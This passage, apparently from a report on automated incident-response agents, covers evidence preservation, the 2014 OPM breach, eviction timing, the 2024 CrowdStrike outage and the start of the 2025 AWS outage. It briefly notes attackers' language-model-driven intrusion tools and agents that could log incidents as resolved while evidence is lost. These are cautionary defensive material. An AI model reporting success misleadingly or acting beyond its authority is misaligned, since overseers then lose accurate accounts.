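The samsclass.info course slides *Acquiring Memory* give rough lifetimes of seconds for registers and cache, and minutes for memory and network state. Actual lifetimes vary. A malicious program that keeps running can stay in memory for days, while a closed connection may disappear from the system's list of connections almost at once. Memory can also contain encryption keys, passwords, and sometimes malicious code that the attacker never saved to disk.

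Data on the disk survives a restart, but it can still be lost while the computer runs. When a user or an attacker deletes a file, its contents usually remain until the system reuses the space. The forensic firm Vestige reports a test on a Windows 7 computer with a 500 GB drive, three-quarters of it free, in which the system had partly overwritten a deleted file within ten minutes. This was one informal test on a now-old machine, but it shows why leaving a computer running for a week is a poor way to preserve evidence.

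The four common responses to a compromised machine preserve quite different items on this list. In the table, termination means deleting a virtual machine rented from a cloud provider.

| Response | Memory and running programs | Live connections | Disk | Logs held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Survive while the machine stays on | Mostly break | Survives, but keeps changing | Survive, and the security service can add to them |
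| Power-off | Disappear | Disappear | Stops changing, though an encrypted disk needs its key | Survive |
| Rebuild | Disappear | Disappear | Mostly disappears, unless someone copied it first | Survive |
| Termination | Disappear | Disappear | Often disappears too, depending on the settings; earlier snapshots survive | Survive |

Isolating a host preserves evidence better than pulling the plug, which is what many worried people would do and which destroys everything in memory. Brezinski and Killalea tell investigators not to shut a machine down until they have finished collecting evidence, partly because the attacker may have altered the shutdown routine to destroy it.

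They also tell investigators to cut off outside ways of changing the evidence before collecting anything, and isolation largely does that. An intruder who has lost the connection can no longer log in to delete logs, remove tools or start encrypting files. VPN Central's *Microsoft Defender can now automatically isolate compromised devices during active attacks* (2026) reports that Microsoft's ransomware playbook recommends isolating machines and leaving them switched on. An agent that isolates a machine within two minutes may therefore save evidence that a slower human response would have lost.

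An analyst can also use the surviving link to request an investigation package from Defender. On Windows, this includes the running processes, current network connections, recent DNS lookups, scheduled tasks and the security event log. Microsoft's list of contents does not include a full copy of memory, so an analyst who needs one has to capture it separately. The collection can fail if the battery is low or the connection is metered, and both are common on laptops.

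A laptop can get stuck in isolation if its VPN cuts it off from Defender. Its memory is still intact, but nobody can read it remotely. Red Canary's troubleshooting steps for such machines include a reboot, which may well reconnect the laptop but erases the memory that isolation had preserved.

Termination deserves the most caution because the loss is easy to miss. Cloud systems often replace a deleted machine with a new one within minutes. Customers notice nothing, and an agent that checks only whether the service is running again would record the system as fully restored.

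### Malware that notices the cut

Isolation can also trigger the destruction it is supposed to prevent. NIST, the US standards agency, gave an example in Revision 2 of its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, published in 2012. A malicious program on a compromised computer regularly pings another machine, sending a short message and waiting for the reply. When a responder disconnects the computer, the pings fail, which triggers the program to overwrite or encrypt everything on the hard drive. NIST concludes that responders should not assume that disconnecting a host has prevented further damage to it.

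Brezinski and Killalea described the same danger ten years earlier. They call such mechanisms "deadman switches" and warn that filtering a machine's traffic may trigger them just as unplugging it does. Microsoft's isolation is a kind of filtering. It keeps the connection to Defender, but that doesn't help if the malware is waiting for a reply from somewhere else.

An agent's usual rollback plan, releasing the host from isolation, reconnects the machine but does not restore encrypted or deleted files. Recovering them depends on the organisation's backups, and the volatile evidence may also be lost.

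How often this happens is unclear. Both documents present it as a possibility without citing a case, and nothing similar happened after the isolation at QNET. Laptops often lose their connections, so most attackers would presumably rather keep a foothold than destroy it when a connection drops. Users would also soon notice malware that wiped a disk whenever the Wi-Fi failed. The danger is probably greater on servers, which are rarely offline and more likely to hold data worth destroying. This is another reason to keep servers out of automatic isolation.

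In April 2025 NIST replaced the old guide with Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management*, which is more favourable to automation. It suggests that organisations consider letting their security tools carry out some containment automatically, such as quarantining malware, moving a compromised computer to an isolated network or halting an infected container (a packaged program that runs apart from others on the same machine). It adds that people should still be able to choose containment actions themselves.

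Revision 3's advice on mitigation does not repeat the warning about failed pings, so an engineer who sets up automatic isolation from the current text alone could easily miss the problem. The omission should not be read as a retraction. The new document is a table of short recommendations, with far less room for worked examples than the old guide had, and nothing in it suggests that such malware has gone away.

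Revision 3 advises organisations to collect and retain evidence under their own procedures, taking into account the chance of a prosecution and the cost of storage. It treats formal evidence handling as unnecessary for many incidents, including most malware infections. It also advises responders to balance quick recovery against the need to watch the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. With an automatic agent, the person who configures it sets that balance in advance for every incident it handles.

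### When the clean-up comes first

Evidence is often at greater risk after isolation, from people who want the machine back. A technician who reinstalls Windows on an infected laptop can return it to its user the same afternoon, but the reinstall erases the evidence investigators would have used to determine which files the attacker opened.

NetDiligence (2013), a cyber-risk firm, says that many organisations lose this evidence by rushing to repair the damage. NetDiligence adds that without the evidence, investigators may be unable to tell whether an intruder reached personal data or only infected a machine. The organisation then cannot defend a claim that the data stayed safe, and may have to notify customers of a breach that may not have happened.

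NetDiligence names no company to which this happened. Organisations that have wiped their own evidence seldom have a reason to say so publicly, so the claim that the mistake is common rests on investigators' experience rather than a documented case. There is little doubt that rebuilding a disk destroys evidence, since investigators cannot learn from the rebuilt disk what was on the old one.

An agent makes the mistake easier to repeat. If it is allowed to isolate, clean and release machines in one sequence, it can close an incident before anyone has asked what was taken, and each step would appear in the log as a success.

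### What to copy first, and what the wait costs

NIST's older guide advises taking a snapshot of a suspect system as early as possible, before responders alter it by accident. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020), in joint advice with agencies from four other countries, also recommends collecting evidence before mitigation. It adds that mitigation should avoid tipping off the attacker, which is a separate reason to wait. An agent that immediately isolates a suspect machine reverses this order.

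Waiting to isolate a host is also risky. Both revisions of NIST's guide warn that an attacker may gain more access or compromise other systems if responders deliberately delay containment, and the older one adds that an organisation that knowingly leaves a compromised machine running may be liable if the attacker uses it against others. The risk depends on the attack. An intruder who has been quietly reading email for six months will probably not do much more harm in the next hour, but ransomware that is spreading now might encrypt a whole department's files in that time.

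Size largely determines what is worth copying first. Lists of running programs, open connections and recent look-ups are small text files that a tool can usually collect in seconds. Memory is much larger. If a laptop has 16 GB of memory and a tool can write it to disk at 200 MB a second, the copy takes 80 seconds, which would have lengthened QNET's 128 seconds by more than half. It also writes 16 GB over free space that may contain the attacker's deleted files. Sending the copy to another machine avoids most of that damage, but takes about an hour and three-quarters over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second.

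For an ordinary workstation under active attack, a workable order is therefore:

1. Collect the small, short-lived records as soon as the first serious alert arrives, and send them off the machine.
2. Isolate the machine without waiting for anything larger, and keep it powered, awake and away from automatic restarts.
3. Copy the memory, using trusted tools and not the programs already on the machine.
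4. Copy the disk in full.
5. Clean or rebuild the machine, and release it only then.

The first step, saving a list of connections, need not delay isolation. At QNET the agent took 102 seconds to decide, which is ample time to save the list in parallel. Defender's routine monitoring may already record some of this information, in which case the extra copy is a backup that takes little effort to make. The drawback is that snapshots from false alarms will accumulate, and some will show what innocent employees were doing.

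Isolating a host before copying its memory is risky because the malware may have a deadman switch that destroys data when the connection drops. On a laptop with recent backups, the risk is usually worth taking, because copying memory first gives a live attacker several more minutes. On a server that holds the only copy of something important, a person should decide, and should probably check the backups first. In the cloud, an agent can cut off a machine's network access and take a snapshot of its disks instead of terminating it. This adds some storage charges and, if the machine keeps running, a small rental charge.

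The third and fourth steps are slow and leave the user without a computer, which leads people to rebuild the machine too early. A spare laptop lets the user return to work the same day, while the original stays isolated and switched on until somebody has copied it.

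## The 2014 eviction at the US Office of Personnel Management and the risk of alerting an attacker

Isolating a computer within two minutes also alerts the attacker controlling it. In 2014 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, instead secretly watched an intruder for about two months so that it could remove all of the intruder's access in one coordinated step. But a second intruder had already got in. That intruder kept its access after the eviction and took background-investigation records on 21.5 million people.

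OPM held these records because it ran background checks on people applying for security clearances. Krebs on Security (2016) noted that the files often recorded whether applicants had sought mental health care, used illegal drugs or run into money trouble through gambling. The main public account of the theft is *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority staff.

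### Sixty-eight days of watching

On 20 March 2014 US-CERT, the federal government's computer emergency team, told OPM that data was leaving its network. *Missed opportunities detailed ahead of personnel agency hack* (Tucker, 2016) reports that the suspicious traffic ran between 10 p.m. and 10 a.m. Rather than expel the intruder, whom the committee calls Hacker X1, OPM worked with US-CERT, the FBI and the National Security Agency to watch how X1 moved and learn what they wanted.

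While X1 was being watched, it took documents about the systems that held the background records, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016). A witness who had worked on the response told the committee that such documents would help an attacker understand how the systems fitted together, and might name relevant accounts and machines.

On 7 May a second intruder, Hacker X2, signed in with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor that did background investigations. X2 installed malware and created a backdoor, a hidden way to return. A committee staffer told Nextgov (*Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012*, 2016) that OPM had increased its surveillance in March, but not enough to spot this. At the time, 99% of users needed only a password to get into OPM's networks.

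OPM then saw X1 load keyloggers, programs that record everything a person types, onto the workstations of several database administrators. X1 could soon have the administrators' passwords. Jeff Wagner, who ran OPM's security operations, later told investigators that "[t]he risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone", and that OPM now risked leaving them in too long.

OPM carried out the eviction, which it called the Big Bang, on 27 May, 68 days after US-CERT's warning and 20 days after X2 had signed in. It reset administrators' accounts, created new accounts for users whose old ones X1 had compromised, and took the affected systems offline. An earlier news report, the Daily Herald's *Missed opportunities to stop OPM cyber breach spelled out*, describes a plan for a three-day weekend, but the committee's date is the first working day after the Memorial Day weekend.

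### What the second intruder took

None of these measures removed X2. In June X2 opened a remote desktop session that reached sensitive servers, and probably got into OPM's mainframe for the first time. The theft of background records began on 3 July, 37 days after the Big Bang, according to an official timeline described in FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015).

| When | What the attackers took | People affected |
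|---|---|---|
| 3 July to August 2014 | Background-investigation records | 21.5 million |
| 15 December 2014 | Personnel records, from an Interior Department data centre | 4.2 million |
| Around 26 March 2015 | Fingerprints | 5.6 million |

These groups overlap. OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center* counts the people whose fingerprints were stolen among the 21.5 million. That group consists of 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, mostly spouses and partners. About 600,000 more people appeared only in the personnel records, which brings the total to 22.1 million.

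OPM detected X2's intrusion on 15 April 2015, 343 days after the sign-in. A contractor had noticed traffic to opmsecurity.org, a domain registered under the name Steve Rogers, the comic-book hero Captain America. OPM's second eviction took about a week. A former homeland security official told FCW that this seemed rather quick, and that it is easier to be sure the malware is gone than to be sure the hackers are.

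The dates of the first eviction are fairly well established. The timeline that FCW obtained, which predates the committee's report by a year, also gives 7 May as the "likely" date of X2's entry. The two sources are not fully independent, since both rely on the same federal investigation. The committee also found traces of December 2013 activity linked to the later thefts, so 7 May may not have been these attackers' first contact with OPM's network. OPM's logs were too sparse to settle this.

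OPM disagreed with much of the report, and the committee's senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, refused to support it. He said that some of its conclusions contradicted the facts the investigation had found (House Oversight Committee Democrats, *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM*, 2016). The objections Nextgov reported were about who was to blame, especially the contractors' role, rather than the order of events.

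The case shows that an eviction can miss an attacker's foothold. It is weaker evidence that an eviction can alert an attacker, because the public accounts do not establish that X2 noticed the eviction or changed plans because of it. However, the committee concluded that the two breaches were likely connected and possibly coordinated. If X1 and X2 were in touch, X2 could have learned on 27 May which of X1's tools OPM could detect, and that OPM had not noticed the misuse of the contractor's login.

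### What the attacker now knows

Intruders who believe nobody has noticed them tend to keep using the same accounts, tools and servers, which lets defenders trace them. If a change to an account's status alerts the intruders, defenders lose this advantage, and reversing the change does not restore it.

The attacker may even learn more when defenders release an isolated host or re-enable a disabled account. Suppose an agent disables a stolen account at 14:30 and an analyst, wrongly concluding that the alert was false, re-enables it at 15:10. The attacker now knows roughly which behaviour set off the agent, how quickly it acts and how long the analysts take to review its decisions. If nobody has changed the password, the attacker can also sign in again and behave more carefully.

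Most of the harm in the payroll clerk's case came from a mistake that a better detector would have prevented. The risk of alerting an attacker is different because it requires a real attacker. Disabling the clerk's account warned nobody, though a mistaken action can still warn a real intruder elsewhere on the network who notices it. If Microsoft's precision figures are right, Defender nearly always disables accounts in response to real attacks, and any of those actions could warn an attacker who still has another way in.

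Improving the detector therefore does not remove the risk of alerting the attacker. Counting how often analysts press Undo does not measure this risk, because they have no reason to reverse a correct containment. Measuring it directly is also hard, because attackers rarely disclose what they noticed.

Defenders can alert an attacker without changing anything on their own systems. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), joint guidance from five countries' agencies available from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, warns responders against pinging an attacker's server, looking up its name or browsing to it. A language-model agent investigating an alert could easily do any of these to gather information. A check based only on whether the agent can undo its changes would allow these actions, because there are no changes to undo.

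### What attackers do after the first containment step

An attacker who loses one account may switch to another. At the small manufacturer described earlier, Defender contained two administrator accounts and the attackers signed in with a third. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists premature credential resets among common mistakes because the attacker probably has several credentials and can use the others, create new ones or forge tickets.

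Active Directory uses tickets to let people use many services without retyping a password. A domain controller issues each ticket and protects it with the secret of a special account, krbtgt. An attacker who has copied that secret can forge tickets for other users even after one employee's password is reset. Under the joint guidance, responders should reset the krbtgt password twice, because the account keeps its last two passwords, and should let the first reset reach all the domain controllers before starting the second. An agent that resets only one employee's password at the first alert leaves the forged tickets working and gives the attacker a reason to use them.

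Blocking an address has a similar weakness. Attackers can easily move to a new server, and the defenders then can't see the traffic they were watching on the old one.

Other attackers hide and wait. In 2020 intruders got into many organisations through tampered updates to SolarWinds Orion, a program for managing networks. Alder reported in The HIPAA Journal that CISA advised extended vigilance after the eviction because this attacker had shown "extreme patience with follow-on activity". The steps for this phase ran over 60 days. An agent that closes an incident when the alerts stop could mistake such a pause for a successful eviction.

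Attackers can also destroy data. The joint guidance warns that a tipped-off attacker may set off ransomware, and malware can start destroying data automatically when it loses its connection. Code Spaces, a company that stored programmers' code on Amazon's cloud, reported on its website in June 2014 that an intruder had entered its cloud control panel and demanded money. Staff changed the passwords, but the intruder had already created spare logins, saw the attempt to regain control and began deleting data. The company lost most of its data and backups, and closed.

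An attacker who expects to lose access may speed up, copying in one night the data they had planned to steal over several months. The warning about ransomware also covers this risk, but clear cases are hard to find because nobody can observe the slower attack that would otherwise have happened.

Attackers can learn that they have been detected from defenders' communications as well as from a disabled account. In November 2023 the FBI and CISA warned that members of Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking help desks, often joined victims' incident-response calls and searched victims' email and chat for discussion of the intrusion. The agencies tell responders to communicate out-of-band, meaning through a channel separate from the network under attack. Security agents need the same rule, because if an agent posts "investigating suspicious sign-ins by this account" in the company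 chat, the attacker may read it before any containment begins.

### Remove everything at once, or contain at once

The argument for coordinated eviction is that partial containment warns an attacker who can still act, so defenders should find every foothold first and then close them all together. TaoSecurity's *My Federal Government Security Crash Program* (2015), published the month OPM announced its breach, called for removing intruders from federal networks this way and avoiding "whack-a-mole". The joint guidance allows credential resets but advises planning them to cover all the compromised accounts and devices.

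CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* shows how much work an eviction can take. It has three phases: finding the attacker's activity and preparing the network, removing the attacker and rebuilding systems, and checking that the eviction worked. CISA's companion advice for executives, *SolarWinds and AD M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders*, warned that the network would have to be off the internet for several days, which few companies would accept for every stolen password.

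Supporters of immediate containment answer that attackers will not wait for defenders to finish investigating. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) concerns attack tools that use language models to automate stages of an intrusion. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at government agencies and critical infrastructure organisations. It found that they let attackers apply existing techniques faster, against more organisations and along more varied paths.

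The headline of Eddy (2026), *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, emphasises speed more than CISA's own alert does. In the alert, CISA asks organisations to designate authorised users who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions", and to practise preserving evidence quickly, including disk images and memory captures. Approving actions in advance does make containment faster, but CISA assigns those actions to designated users and never recommends that an agent take them alone.

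The FBI's director was more direct, saying that the aim of the agency's new Countershift programme was to help organisations "respond faster" (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). Industry is pushing in the same direction. In a survey reported in a sponsored Cybersecurity Dive article, *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn't* (2026), 91% of security practitioners planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027. That figure is about autonomy in general, and according to the article's title, containment is harder to trust than detection.

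CISA now keeps its announcement of the joint guidance (CISA, 2020) in an archive of material that may not reflect current policy, but that label is general and does not retract the guidance. In July 2025 the agency released new software for planning evictions (*Eviction Strategies Tool Released*, CISA, 2025), which matches responders' findings to a database of countermeasures and can produce a plan within minutes. Jermaine Roebuck, who leads threat hunting at CISA, told MeriTalk that organisations had struggled with "the correct sequencing of actions", which is much the same concern as in 2020.

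The database covers the risk of alerting an attacker less carefully than the old guidance did. Its entry on disabling privileged accounts, which CISA uses to warn about locking out every administrator, does not list alerting the attacker among the risks. A plan assembled from such entries in a few minutes can put the steps in a sensible order and still miss any footholds that nobody has found yet.

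### How fast, and how many ways in

The disagreement comes down mostly to two assumptions: how much harm the attacker will do while defenders watch, and how likely it is that watching will reveal footholds they would otherwise miss. A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Let *h* be the harm the attacker does per hour and *T* the hours spent watching. Let *p₀* be the chance that containment now would remove every foothold, *p₁* the chance after watching, and *L* the loss if a warned attacker keeps some access. Waiting is worthwhile only if

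*h* × *T* < (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *L*

If *L* is $1 million and watching the attacker for a week would raise the chance of complete removal from 40% to 80%, waiting is worth up to $400,000, or about $2,400 an hour. An intruder reading one mailbox might do less damage than that. Ransomware that is already encrypting a department's files almost certainly does more, so the agent should contain it at once. The agent should also act at once if the attacker has only one foothold, because *p₀* is already close to 1 and there is little left to learn.

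These numbers are invented, and a defender will not know the real ones during an attack. The model also assumes that watching helps, but at OPM *p₁* may well have been lower than *p₀*, because X2 signed in on the 48th day of the watch.

The best argument the case offers for acting early is that evicting X1 in late March would probably have stopped it from taking some of the documents it took during the watch, and the backdoor of 7 May would not yet have existed. The background records might still have been stolen, however. X2 could still have logged in later with the contractor's credentials, since a password was enough. The committee concluded that two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, would have prevented X2's continued access. OPM did not adopt it for remote logons until early 2015.

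The case also supports the advice to find every foothold before acting. OPM tried to do this but could not see enough of its network to succeed. An agent that disabled X1's accounts at the first alert would also have missed X2, because OPM had no alert about X2. It would also have ended the surveillance that showed OPM how close X1 was getting to the background records.

Faster attack tools settle the dispute less clearly than vendors suggest. Greater speed raises *h*, which favours immediate containment. But CISA also reports a greater variety of attack paths, and an attacker who has tried more paths may have more footholds, which lowers *p₀* and makes hasty containment less likely to remove the attacker completely. Automated attackers could also react to a tip-off within seconds, though CISA's alert does not describe any that did.

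A security agent can at least look for other footholds before it acts, as Defender did at QNET. If it finds none, it can reasonably isolate one laptop. If it finds the intruder's tools on five servers, and nobody is encrypting or copying anything yet, it should preserve the short-lived evidence and contact a person through a separate channel.

When defenders want to contain an attacker without alerting them, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests reducing the privileges of affected accounts and devices. For example, an agent could remove a stolen account's access to the payroll database but leave its mailbox working. The attacker may mistake the refusal for an ordinary permissions error, at least for a while. If the attacker suspects nothing, the defenders can keep watching. An administrator can later restore the access from a record of the old permissions.

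## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 and the machines its withdrawal could not reach

An administrator can restore old permissions from a record only while the system that applies them is still running. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then millions of computers had crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the fix. People spent days repairing them, often one at a time.

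CrowdStrike's engineers wrote the update, and the company's automated systems checked it and sent it to customers, as they did several times a day. No AI agent made this decision, but the way the undo failed is relevant to security and IT agents. The correction depended on the same computers that the update had broken, so it was unavailable where people needed it.

### How one file stopped Windows

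CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, relies on a program called a sensor that watches for attacks on each customer's computer. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, and loads early in start-up to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. A fault in the kernel crashes the whole computer, whereas an ordinary program usually crashes alone.

CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, it sent out channel files, which hold configuration data describing newly observed attack techniques. It did not release these files in stages, and the setting that let customers stay behind did not apply to them.

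CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. In February 2024 the company added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. The definition of this detection method listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. For months this did no harm, because every rule that CrowdStrike tested or released had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value.

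On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. The program that checks rules before release was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it passed the rule. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a 21st value, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had released four earlier rules of this type in March and April without trouble, and it later cited that record as one reason it had trusted the new ones. But none of the earlier rules had used the faulty part, so the record was weaker evidence than it seemed. An agent's history of clean rollbacks has the same weakness if every rollback so far has been easy.

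### Withdrawn, but not from the machines that had crashed

The dates below come from CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the page where the company posted repair instructions and progress reports.

| Date in July 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19th, 04:09 UTC | CrowdStrike releases the faulty file, just after midnight in Atlanta and early afternoon in Sydney |
| 19th, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike replaces it with a good version |
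| 22nd | CrowdStrike introduces automated repair techniques |
| 23rd | CrowdStrike adds the faulty file to its list of known-bad files |
| 24th | More than 97% of Windows sensors are online, compared with before the update |
| 29th | About 99% are online |

The withdrawal protected any computer that had not yet received the file. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the file could affect only Windows computers that ran a recent version of the sensor and were online during those 78 minutes. A laptop that stayed off until 05:30 received the good version and did not crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

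When a crashed computer restarted, the sensor loaded early and read the faulty file from the disk. The computer would crash again the next time Windows notified the sensor about a named pipe, unless the computer had already connected to the internet and downloaded the good file. CrowdStrike therefore advised customers to restart the machine, preferably with a network cable plugged in, because a wired connection comes up considerably faster than Wi-Fi. Some machines recovered this way, but restarting did not fix the rest.

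Four days later, CrowdStrike added the faulty file to the known-bad list, which could automatically free some machines stuck in a reboot loop if they had a strong network connection. CrowdStrike does not report how many recovered this way.

Delta Air Lines, one of the customers hit hardest, later sued CrowdStrike, alleging that it released the file "without any rollback capabilities" (Delta Air Lines, 2024). CrowdStrike maintains that it reverted the defect at 05:27. The two statements are compatible because they concern different systems. CrowdStrike rolled back the file it was distributing but had no dependable way to roll back a computer that would not stay on. A log on CrowdStrike's side would have recorded a successful undo at 05:27 while millions of machines were still down.

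### Repair at each machine

To fix a computer that kept crashing, someone had to start Windows in a limited mode that does not load the sensor, or start the machine from a USB stick, and then delete the faulty file. The fix is simple but usually needs a person at the keyboard. CrowdStrike published a video so that employees working from home could do it themselves.

Virtual servers in the cloud were easier to reach. An administrator could detach the crashed server's disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the file there and put the disk back. This worked because the cloud provider's controls do not depend on the crashed copy of Windows. CrowdStrike also suggested rolling the disk back to a snapshot taken before 04:09. This was quicker, but it discarded everything written to the disk after the snapshot. If the last snapshot was taken at midnight, a server that stored customer orders could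 lose four hours of them.

Disk encryption was a second obstacle. BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows, normally unlocks the disk automatically at start-up. When someone starts the machine in an unusual way, BitLocker may require a recovery key, a 48-digit number that few employees have to hand. Organisations store these keys centrally, and CrowdStrike's instructions explained how to retrieve them from Active Directory, Microsoft's cloud and several device-management products.

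Active Directory runs on Windows servers, which could be crashing because of the same file. The technician then had to repair the server that held the keys before repairing anything else, and if that server's own disk was encrypted, its key had to come from somewhere else. CrowdStrike mentions the need for keys but does not say how many organisations could not get them, so how often this happened is unclear. It did publish a procedure for recovering without the keys. Keeping a printed copy of the keys for a few essential servers in a safe would also solve the problem, much as an emergency account lets locked-out administrators back in.

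The amount of work grew with the number of machines. If *N* machines each need *t* minutes of attention and *W* people share the work, the repair takes roughly

*N* × *t* / *W*

New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said the airline had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. If each reset took 15 minutes, a plausible but assumed figure, the work would take 10,000 hours, or a full working week for 250 technicians, not counting desktop computers and departure boards. In contrast, CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes, and would have taken just as long if only 85 machines had crashed instead of 8.5 million.

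Many agents can likewise make changes faster than those changes can be undone. One command can change the settings on thousands of machines in seconds, but if the change breaks their connection to the agent, each machine has to be restored separately. Limiting how many machines an agent may change at once therefore also limits how long it takes to restore them.

CrowdStrike's percentages cover all of its Windows sensors, including those that never crashed, and the company did not publish the total. If, for example, one sensor in five went down, 97% online would mean that up to 15% of the crashed machines were still off five days later. The percentage online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to full recovery. A working sensor also does not show that the machine's applications are working.

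### Delta's five days of cancellations

Most airlines other than Delta had their systems running again after a few hours but needed a few days to return to normal operations, according to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Delta took longer and cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, compared with about 1,500 at United. Its CEO expected operations to be back to normal on 25 July, six days after CrowdStrike withdrew the file, according to WRTV's *Delta CEO says operations should be back to normal Thursday*.

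Delta's cancellations got worse after the first day. It cancelled 32% of its flights on Friday, when the outage began, and 36% on Sunday, CIO Dive reported from flight-tracking data. Bastian explained that a tool for tracking crews could not process the number of changes that the shutdown had triggered. Airlines use such tools to match pilots and flight attendants with flights. After two days of cancellations many crews are in the wrong city, and a repaired server does not move them. (Outages that sustain themselves after the cause is gone are the subject of the next section.)

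The outage thus had three different recovery times:

| What had to recover | How long it took |
|---|---|
| The file that CrowdStrike was distributing | 78 minutes from its release |
| The computers | Hours for some; about ten days for 99% of sensors to be online |
| Delta's flight schedule | About six days |

The second and third overlap, since an airline can fly a normal schedule while some office computers are still down. Neither follows from the first, which is the easiest for a vendor to promise.

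Delta put the cost at about $500 million. Fox Business' *Delta estimates CrowdStrike outage cost airline $380M in revenue* gives the breakdown from the airline's filing with the US securities regulator: $380 million in lost revenue, mainly refunds and other payments to customers, and $170 million in expenses, minus $50 million for fuel that Delta did not burn. Most of this is compensation in the sense used earlier, because a refund returns passengers' money but cannot restore a wedding or job interview they missed.

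The companies still dispute who should bear the cost. Delta alleges that testing the file on a single computer would have exposed the fault, and that it received the file even though it had not enabled automatic updates. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame the slow recovery on Delta's outdated IT and its refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice, while CrowdStrike said its own chief executive had contacted him personally and got no reply.

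In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike, along with a narrowed fraud claim, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. The two sides were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike published its quarterly report for the period to April 2026. In the same report, CrowdStrike said that on 20 May 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a separate suit brought against it by passengers.

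*US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the US Transportation Department has closed its own investigation of Delta without seeking penalties. The department found that Delta's passengers had received prompt refunds and adequate help with their baggage, but this does not settle why the recovery took so long.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file for Delta and United at the same moment, so the comparison between them suggests that Delta's own systems had a large effect on its recovery time. It does not show that Delta was careless. Bastian said Delta relied on CrowdStrike and Microsoft more heavily than any other airline, and KQED reported that more than half of Delta's IT systems ran on Windows. Recovery time depended on the customer as well as on the fault. If a vendor quotes a single recovery time for an automated action, that figure probably covers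 only the vendor's part of the work.

### Smaller releases and another way in

By August 2024 CrowdStrike had changed how it releases channel files. It now tests every new rule, tries it on a small group of machines and then releases it to successively larger groups, pausing to collect data before each step. Customers can choose where and when they receive the files. CrowdStrike also corrected the miscount and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, so a similar mismatch should no longer crash the computer.

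Staged release limits *N*, the number of machines to repair. If the first group had been 1% of the machines that crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 would have gone down. This works only if someone notices the crashes before the release continues. A crashed computer cannot report that it has crashed, so the monitoring must count it as a failure when a group of machines suddenly stops reporting.

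Staging also delays protection. CrowdStrike sends these files out quickly because attackers change their techniques quickly, and the faulty file was a response to newly observed attacks. A customer who waits a day for each file avoids most bad releases but spends that day without the newest protection. For most servers the wait seems worth it, since the sensor's other defences keep working in the meantime.

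None of these changes helps a computer that is already crashing. For that case, Microsoft announced quick machine recovery in November 2024 and added it to Windows 11 in 2025. When a computer repeatedly fails to start, it switches to a recovery environment, a small copy of Windows kept apart from the main one. The recovery environment connects to the internet, looks for a fix that Microsoft has published and applies it, so the fix does not have to pass through the software that is crashing.

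The feature still needs a network that the recovery environment can join. A computer on an office network that requires a company certificate may not get online, and would still need a technician. Microsoft must also have prepared a fix for the particular fault, which is realistic when millions of machines fail together but much less likely when an agent breaks a few hundred machines with a setting that only one company uses. That company has to set up and test its own backup way of reaching its machines before it lets the agent change them.

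## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025 and failures that outlast their cause

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file quickly, but the correction could not reach many of the computers that needed it. When Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in October 2025, the correction reached customers within fifteen minutes. Some AWS services still took almost twelve more hours to recover, because the original fault had caused other faults that continued without it.

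### Two programs and an empty address

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS customers and many of AWS's own services rely on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. For DynamoDB, these are load balancers, which spread incoming requests over many servers.

The set of load balancers changes constantly, so AWS used two kinds of rule-based IT agent to keep the addresses up to date. The Planner monitored the load balancers and wrote plans listing which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. Enactors carried out the plans. AWS ran three Enactors independently so that updates would continue if one failed.

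According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two of the Enactors interfered with each other on the night of 19 October:

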